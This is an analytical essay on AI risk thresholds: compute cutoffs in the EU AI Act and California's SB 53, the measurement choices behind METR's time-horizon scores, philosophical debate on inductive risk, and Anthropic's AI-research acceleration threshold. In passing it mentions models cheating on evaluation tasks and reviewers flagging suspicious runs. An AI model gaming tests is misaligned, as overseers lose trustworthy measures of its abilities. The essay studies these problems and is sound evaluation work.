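Training operations don't directly harm anyone, so lawmakers who set a compute threshold must choose both to use compute as a proxy for risk and how much of it should trigger duties. The link between compute and capability supports the choice of proxy, but it doesn't favour the EU's cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> operations over California's 10<sup>26</sup>.

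The count of operations is also less exact than it looks. For common kinds of language model, a good approximation is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, would take

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

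which is just below the EU's threshold. If the developer had really used 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.92 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly twice the threshold. An outsider who has to guess the size of the training data could easily make an error of this size.

| Estimate | If the true figure is half | If the true figure is double | Compared with 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below |
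| 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Could be either |
| 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Could be either |
| 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above |

If estimates can be off by a factor of two in either direction, a model estimated at between 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> could be on either side of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Developers know their own training runs, so their estimates should be more accurate. The Commission's guidelines ask them for estimates accurate to within 30%, but a developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> might still have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>. SB 53 has no comparable margin.

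How much this error matters depends on the developer. If leading training runs grow fourfold a year, they double every six months, so a twofold error mostly changes when a frontier company's duties begin. A smaller developer whose models stay near the threshold may never have those duties if its estimate is too low.

Using the wrong parameter count can cause a much larger error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations with the smaller count, which is the right one, and about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> with the larger. Someone who used the larger count would place the model well above the EU's threshold, when its training compute is only about a third of that threshold.

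The laws also differ in which compute they count. California's law includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The AI Act's recital also mentions the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has produced. The same model can therefore have different totals under the two laws, so a risk report that gives a compute figure should state what the figure includes.

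### How many models are above the thresholds

A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations picked out one or two leading models in 2023, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. Fewer had reached 10<sup>26</sup>, though Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast 103 to 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>. They also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would catch about 14 to 16 models a year. This keeps the number of regulated models stable, but a model could escape regulation because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even if the smaller model was no less dangerous than before.

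California's revenue threshold narrows the group further. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Developers have a reason to stop just below a threshold if crossing it brings new duties. Firms have done this in France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees and economists found an unusually large number of firms with 49. But staff numbers are exact and public, while most AI developers don't publish their training compute. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a group of models at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> would look much like one spread from 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Public estimates are too coarse to show whether developers are avoiding the thresholds.

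A model that falls below a compute threshold is weak evidence that its developer was avoiding regulation, because developers can have other reasons to use less compute. DeepSeek, for example, had limited access to advanced chips and strong commercial reasons to train efficiently. Leading companies would probably lose more by training a weaker model than they would save on paperwork. The incentive to stay below a threshold is likely to be stronger for developers close to it, or where the duties are heavier. Participants in the summit discussions described by the OECD did not settle how to make thresholds harder to game. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, which prevents a company from escaping the $500 million threshold by splitting itself up.

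### The argument over clear but arbitrary lines

A threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Nothing special happens to a model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a developer can check early and easily whether it will cross that number. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's AI law, considering how early a company can tell it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat which companies to cover as one of the design choices California still faces.

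The case is strongest when crossing the threshold leads only to closer examination. If the proxy wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer has to write some documents and run tests, which can show that the model is harmless. The case is weaker when crossing the threshold leads to a ban or very expensive safeguards. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold mainly to trigger disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less harm to the companies above it.

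A compute threshold can still miss dangerous models below it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. A year later he signed a bill with the same compute threshold. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

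The working group behind SB 53 also rejected relying on a single measure. It pointed to the AI Act's alternatives, which include test results, the size of the dataset and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that don't meet the numerical criteria. These additions fix some of the errors of a compute threshold but make the rule more complex. They also add new cutoffs, such as the 10,000 users, which must also be justified.

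The two sides disagree less about the number than about its purpose. A compute threshold can work well as a filter even if it is somewhat arbitrary. It causes trouble when people mistake it for a finding about danger, and the EU's terminology makes that mistake easy. "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" sounds like the result of a risk assessment, but a model can be presumed to qualify based only on the number of operations used to train it. California's term, "frontier model", implies less about risk. A risk report can avoid the problem by stating that training took an estimated 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that the AI Act therefore presumes the model to have high-impact capabilities. Determining whether the model is dangerous requires separate evidence.

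### Proposals for governments to set the levels

These laws use numerical cutoffs to determine who is covered, but they let companies decide which capabilities are too dangerous and how much risk to accept. Several proposals in late 2026 would have moved some of those decisions to governments.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and the committee devotes a section to defining them. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and the committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee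 action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Both sides could compare their results with a public threshold, though they could still disagree about the test or the decision rule.

*AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) comes from Microsoft, a company that these laws affect. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wants governments to set "graduated boundaries" for AI systems that do AI research on their own, with safeguards and limits that become stricter as autonomy, capability and risk increase. For other dangerous capabilities, it wants legislation to give governments powers in advance, starting with demands for information and testing and extending, where necessary, to restrictions on computing power. Microsoft is more cautious about outright bans, and calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to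 put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. The executive summary gives no value for any of these boundaries. Words such as "autonomy" would need the same kind of definition as "many" and "significantly" in the company frameworks.

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes further towards a working scale. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. The scheme is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

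Government control would change who is accountable for a threshold, and voters can remove a government more easily than they can remove a company's board. The threshold would still be a policy choice rather than a scientific result, because agencies would have to decide how much danger justifies each safeguard. Lawmakers might bargain over the answer, as they did over California's revenue figure. A six-month deadline also leaves little time to test hazard levels against rare events. If agencies rely on expert judgement to meet it, they should name the experts and report how much they disagreed, so that a later government can tell which levels were based on evidence and which were guesses.

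## Identifying the choices inside a measurement

A government agency that set hazard levels for AI would still depend on test scores, and the people who produce those scores make choices of their own. They decide which tasks to use, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, what to compare it with, what counts as success, how to combine the results and how to express the uncertainty. Two careful teams could test the same model, make these choices differently and report different numbers without either making a mistake. A reader can look for these six choices in any evaluation, in roughly the order the testers made them.

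### From the tasks to the interval

Testers tend to prefer tasks that a computer can grade, because they can run these hundreds of times at little cost. This favours well-defined problems over the vaguer ones that make up much of everyday work. METR used both kinds in its November 2026 tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on the tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

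Models can also perform much worse on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, one extrapolated from METR's tests and the other based on what OpenAI and Google found inside their own companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated them from a separate index of AI capability rather than from METR's measurements of those models, so the difference between test tasks and real work may explain only part of the gap.

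A score also depends on how hard the testers work to draw out the model's ability, which evaluators call elicitation. METR tries out different tools and settings on a small practice set, fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, and then runs the main test. Afterwards it checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. If a team skips these steps, a low score may mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't find a way to get it to. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, has the same weakness. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that red-teaming results depend on the testers' expertise and creativity; real attackers may be more skilled than the testers.

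The choice of baseline can affect a measured speed-up as much as the model does. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison group already had a capable AI model, so the gain over people working without AI could be much larger. OpenAI's threshold for biology counts all help beyond the tools available in 2021, so a speed-up measured against a 2026 model would be weak evidence of whether a model had reached such a threshold.

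Whether a model's performance counts as good can depend on the standard for success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A report that gave only the index rankings would make those two models sound impressive, even though they fell short of the employee standard.

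Testers who combine results also have to decide how much each task should count. METR's tasks come in families of one to 20 similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own (16 × ¼). It would count 16 times as much without weights, and the same if every family had equal weight. This choice matters little, because METR found that dropping the weights changed its results by less than 10%.

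An interval covers only the sources of error that the analyst includes. METR compares models with the time people take on each task and treats those times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times, which widened METR's intervals by 14%.

### METR's time horizon and the 50% convention

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends on all six choices. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can work alone for 12 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added tasks that should take people far longer than METR's original ones. The original chart had shown horizons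 doubling about every four months, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially after the update.

METR measures a task's length by paying people to attempt it and timing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. These people are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in METR's earlier set had no valid times, and that METR used an expert's value for those tasks instead.

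METR then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a March research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

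t = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives the other rows of this table.

| Success rate | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 120 hours |
| 50% | About 12 hours |
| 80% | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
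| 90% | About 18 minutes |
| 99% | About 20 seconds |

These figures are all points on one model's curve, which is least reliable at its ends. No task in the set took longer than 30 hours, so the 120-hour figure is an extrapolation. At the other end, models sometimes fail very easy tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

There are good statistical reasons to avoid very high or very low success rates. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. But nothing about the risks of AI makes 50% the right rate to use. A criminal who can easily retry and check the results might do harm with a model that succeeds one time in ten, whereas a company that wants an AI agent to work unattended may need a success rate well above 80%. If a company set a threshold at "an eight-hour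 time horizon" without naming a success rate, Opus 4.6 would be well above it at 50% and well below it at 80%.

Retrying also helps less than one would expect from the 50% figure. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help the criminal only on the mixed third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if the attempts were independent.

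The choice of success rate can also affect how fast progress appears. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon therefore grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. Between the two estimates, METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error in its curve fitting, so improvements in the models may account for only part of this difference. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both rates.

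*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues against using any fixed success rate and proposes comparing models' reliability with people's on tasks of the same length. This makes some sense, because people fail at long tasks too. But METR has given little weight to its data on human failures, because the people it paid had weak incentives to finish the longest tasks. A human standard based on that data would depend partly on how METR structured their pay.

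### How far the other choices move the result

The table below lists METR's convention for each of the six choices and the effect of choosing differently. The figures for failed attempts and for errors in human times are ErnestScribbler's, and the rest of the evidence is METR's.

| Choice | METR's convention | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 230, mostly software, some of them public | Using only the private tasks cuts Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
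| Effort | Tools and settings tuned on a practice set | Too small a token budget could lower the result |
| Baseline | Skilled newcomers' times, successful attempts only | Taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47% |
| Success | Automatic pass or fail, with checks for cheating | Judging the work as a whole lowers performance substantially |
| Combination | A logistic curve, read at 50% | Other reasonable curves lower recent models' results by up to 35% |
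| Interval | 95%, reflecting the limited number of tasks | Adding errors in human times widens it by 14% |

When METR altered its data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, the model's 50% horizon surprisingly fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

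The curve can also differ from the results near the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. METR put its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes, because the model failed all the two-to-four-hour tasks and those failures lowered the whole curve.

The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public problems about optimising machine-learning code. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

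Errors in the task lengths also affect the estimated horizon. METR found that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which just includes the lower figure. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the model having nearly saturated the test, which left few long tasks that could distinguish a good model from a better one.

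This problem got worse with stronger models. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper bound on its abilities, but couldn't find one. It relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Harder tasks help, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

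The rate of growth is much more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every model's horizon does not change the doubling time. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the error would grow with the length of the task and could affect the trend. Still, a threshold for the speed of progress would probably be less affected by a change of method than one stated in hours.

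### Whether the score measures what the threshold is about

A precise score can be a poor measure of what a threshold describes. Kasirzadeh treats a safety framework as a measurement model, which links the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, to things people can observe, such as test results. Such a model needs reliability, meaning that different assessors get consistent results, and validity, meaning that the results reflect what they are supposed to measure. A test that gave every laboratory the same result would still lack validity if the skill it tested had little to do with causing a catastrophe.

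Nguyen and Fithian break validity into questions that apply well beyond METR's test. They ask whether the tasks represent real ones, whether a single number for each model and each task describes the results well, and whether human time means the same thing across tasks. They generously assume that the answer to all three is yes, then use METR's data to test whether human time predicts how hard a task is for AI and whether equal steps in human time are equal steps in difficulty.

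On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts well overall how hard it is for AI. But tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the pattern of the existing ones. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor, as it was for AI success in understanding video.

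Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each additional degree is the same amount of extra heat. If that is right, a doubled time horizon is a fact about task lengths, and showing that the model has become twice as capable or twice as dangerous requires a separate argument.

### The objection from inductive risk

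A critic might say that separating measurements from thresholds is hopeless if every step of a measurement involves choices. Philosophers have debated a version of this objection since the 1950s under the name of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

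How much evidence is needed to say that a model has not reached a threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability that it has reached the threshold is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If wrongly clearing it would be 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%. Tests can help estimate the probability, but they can't determine whether the right ratio is 19 or 99.

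Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to combine that with the consequences of error. Jeffrey added that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, each with different consequences if it is wrong, so a scientist couldn't pick a single standard that suited them all. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey disagreed, because having a degree of belief in something is different from accepting a statement about that degree.

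Jeffrey's answer suits the last step of an evaluation, where a tester can report a score and an interval and let someone else choose the cutoff. It helps less with the earlier steps, because for AI the probability comes from tests that already contain the testers' choices.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Heather Douglas, 2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, to show how a measurement can contain a choice. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Counting them as cancerous risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless regulation, while not counting them risks leaving people exposed. Neither the final tumour count nor a probability calculated from it shows that the pathologist made this judgement.

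AI testers face the same problem when a model may have cheated. METR uses software and human reviewers to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide the scores. If they treat a doubtful success as cheating and count it as a failure, the time horizon falls and the model looks less capable. That decision would be cautious in an advertisement for the model, but in a risk report it could mean missing a danger.

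Gregor Betz defended something close to Jeffrey's position in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). Scientists who are unsure can weaken a claim until no one could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a range or stating the assumptions a result depends on. A pathologist could report the tumour count both with and without the borderline slides. A tester could report that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 5 to 12 hours, depending on the method. People who disagree strongly about how bad an error would be could accept either statement.

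A hedged result such as "5.3 to 66 hours" is easy to defend, but a company with an eight-hour threshold can't use it to decide what to do. Someone also has to choose which alternatives to include in the range and how much doubt is reasonable. Betz's approach therefore doesn't remove every value judgement, but it makes the remaining ones smaller and easier to see.

Rudner and Douglas seem right that every evaluation involves some judgement about the consequences of error, but a measurement is still less a matter of choice than a threshold. With the success rate set at 50%, METR's main alternative analyses put Opus 4.6 at between roughly five and 12 hours, and no sensible analysis of the same runs would have given ten minutes. A company could set its threshold at one hour or one month, because the runs don't limit that choice. The difference is one of degree, and testers can increase it by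 stating their conventions, showing the results under alternatives, and naming the judgements they couldn't avoid.

As with thresholds, it helps to make these choices before the results are in. Ziosi and colleagues place both kinds of choice in the planning stage of risk management, so the same people may choose a test while knowing which result would suit them.

A good report on Opus 4.6 would need only a paragraph or two. It would give the 50% horizon with its interval, the 80% horizon, and the result for private tasks alone. It would also state how many runs the reviewers found doubtful, and what the horizon would have been if they had decided all of those the other way. If the company's cutoff was eight hours at 50% success, the model would be above it in the standard analysis but below it on private tasks alone. The report should then state which analysis the company used to judge the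 model against the cutoff, and whether it had chosen that analysis before seeing the results.

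## Reporting a result close to the cutoff: Anthropic's factor of two

In 2026 Anthropic had to report on a cutoff that its own measurements had almost reached, a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by AI systems that help with AI research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. On November 5 METR estimated it at about two, and five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the cutoff. These statements may be consistent, because they mix measurement, forecast and judgement in different proportions, but few readers could have worked that out from the statements alone.

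### What has to double

Anthropic worries that automated AI research could speed up AI progress so much that every other threat in its policy develops very quickly. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is substitution, meaning Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities to double, and it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

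The doubling has to hold against two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions, over at least three generations of models.

A footnote explains the arithmetic. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the effective scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double that rate equals two normal years of growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the nine would give only 18, which is about 1.3 times the normal rate. By the same arithmetic, a cutoff of 1.5 would mean 27-fold growth in a year, and a cutoff of 3 would mean 729-fold growth.

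The February 2026 wording was looser, with 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, and until Anthropic clarified it in April, it could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity. The two readings differ greatly in practice, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls in October. Neither figure can be compared with a cutoff of two, because neither measures how fast the models improve.

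Version 3.4 also replaces that fixed period with the two baselines. This probably makes the comparison more relevant to current models, but it requires Anthropic to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

Anthropic does not explain in the threshold's text or footnotes why it set the cutoff at two rather than 1.5 or 3. It worries that acceleration will cause further acceleration, but nothing suggests that this begins at exactly two. The company also writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Possible reasons for choosing two are that a doubling is easy to remember and perhaps too large for an ordinary run of good models to produce by chance.

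The consequences of meeting the threshold are fairly mild. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for problems, and produce risk reports with outside review. It had already launched the security projects by April. The plan doesn't include a pause, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause. Declaring the threshold met too early would therefore harm the company much less than an unnecessary pause would, which is a reason to prefer a cautious decision rule.

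### February: a survey about a different threshold

When Anthropic admitted in February that its assessments had become "more subjective" than it wanted, it was applying an older threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Its evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold came mainly from the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weak evidence.

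The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even if everyone chose that answer, it would not show that the chance was small.

Five people gave higher answers at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

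METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. But Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, so the process was likely to make the model look less capable. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's opening line that their answers would help determine whether the model had reached the threshold.

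METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who reports only "we agree" can therefore hide that a correct determination rested on poor evidence.

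METR's most consequential criticism was that the survey was about replacing people, so it provided little evidence on whether progress had doubled. Progress could speed up enormously without any researcher losing a job, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. By the time METR began its review in March, the rewritten policy had a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR recommended finer answer options, including one for chances below 1%, and more use of leading indicators such as the efficiency of algorithms over time.

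### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Over the summer the evidence moved closer to the cutoff. In June METR thought that Claude Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August report, AI assistance had made the company's AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. A forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, adds that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, but without meeting the policy's definition of a doubling. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low".

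METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

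The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic believed the true figure was probably lower still. But readers told only that a company is below a cutoff will tend to assume there is some margin. Here the margin was 0.03, on a quantity that nobody can measure to within a tenth. The private version included this information in one sentence, and it is hard to see how publishing that sentence would have helped a competitor.

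METR later reviewed the August report and judged the catastrophic risk low, even though Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so Anthropic could have reported the threshold as possibly crossed without changing its view of the risk.

### How METR got 1.9

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as that review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

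The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if an index gained 10 points a year before a given date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio of the slopes would be 1.9. This ratio matches the policy's definition of doubling fairly well, because a ratio of two means that one year now brings as many points as two years did before.

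METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR's other analyses varied more.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
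| METR's overall judgement, including other evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Much of the spread comes from an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so this assumption affects how far apart two models' scores are, and therefore how steep each line is. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. More testing of the same models would narrow the interval in the first row but would not show which assumption is right.

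The choice of models also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. The unreleased models make it less likely that there was a single jump and no lasting change in the trend, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

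Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case adding their results could mislead. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, so a slow period for Anthropic before October 2025 would be a poor choice.

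Even dividing progress into a "before" and an "after" is a modelling choice. Epoch AI has fitted several shapes to capability scores, including a single straight line, a line with one break, and curves that steepen gradually. A gradual curve has no single old rate to double, so the ratio depends on which two periods the analyst compares.

### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

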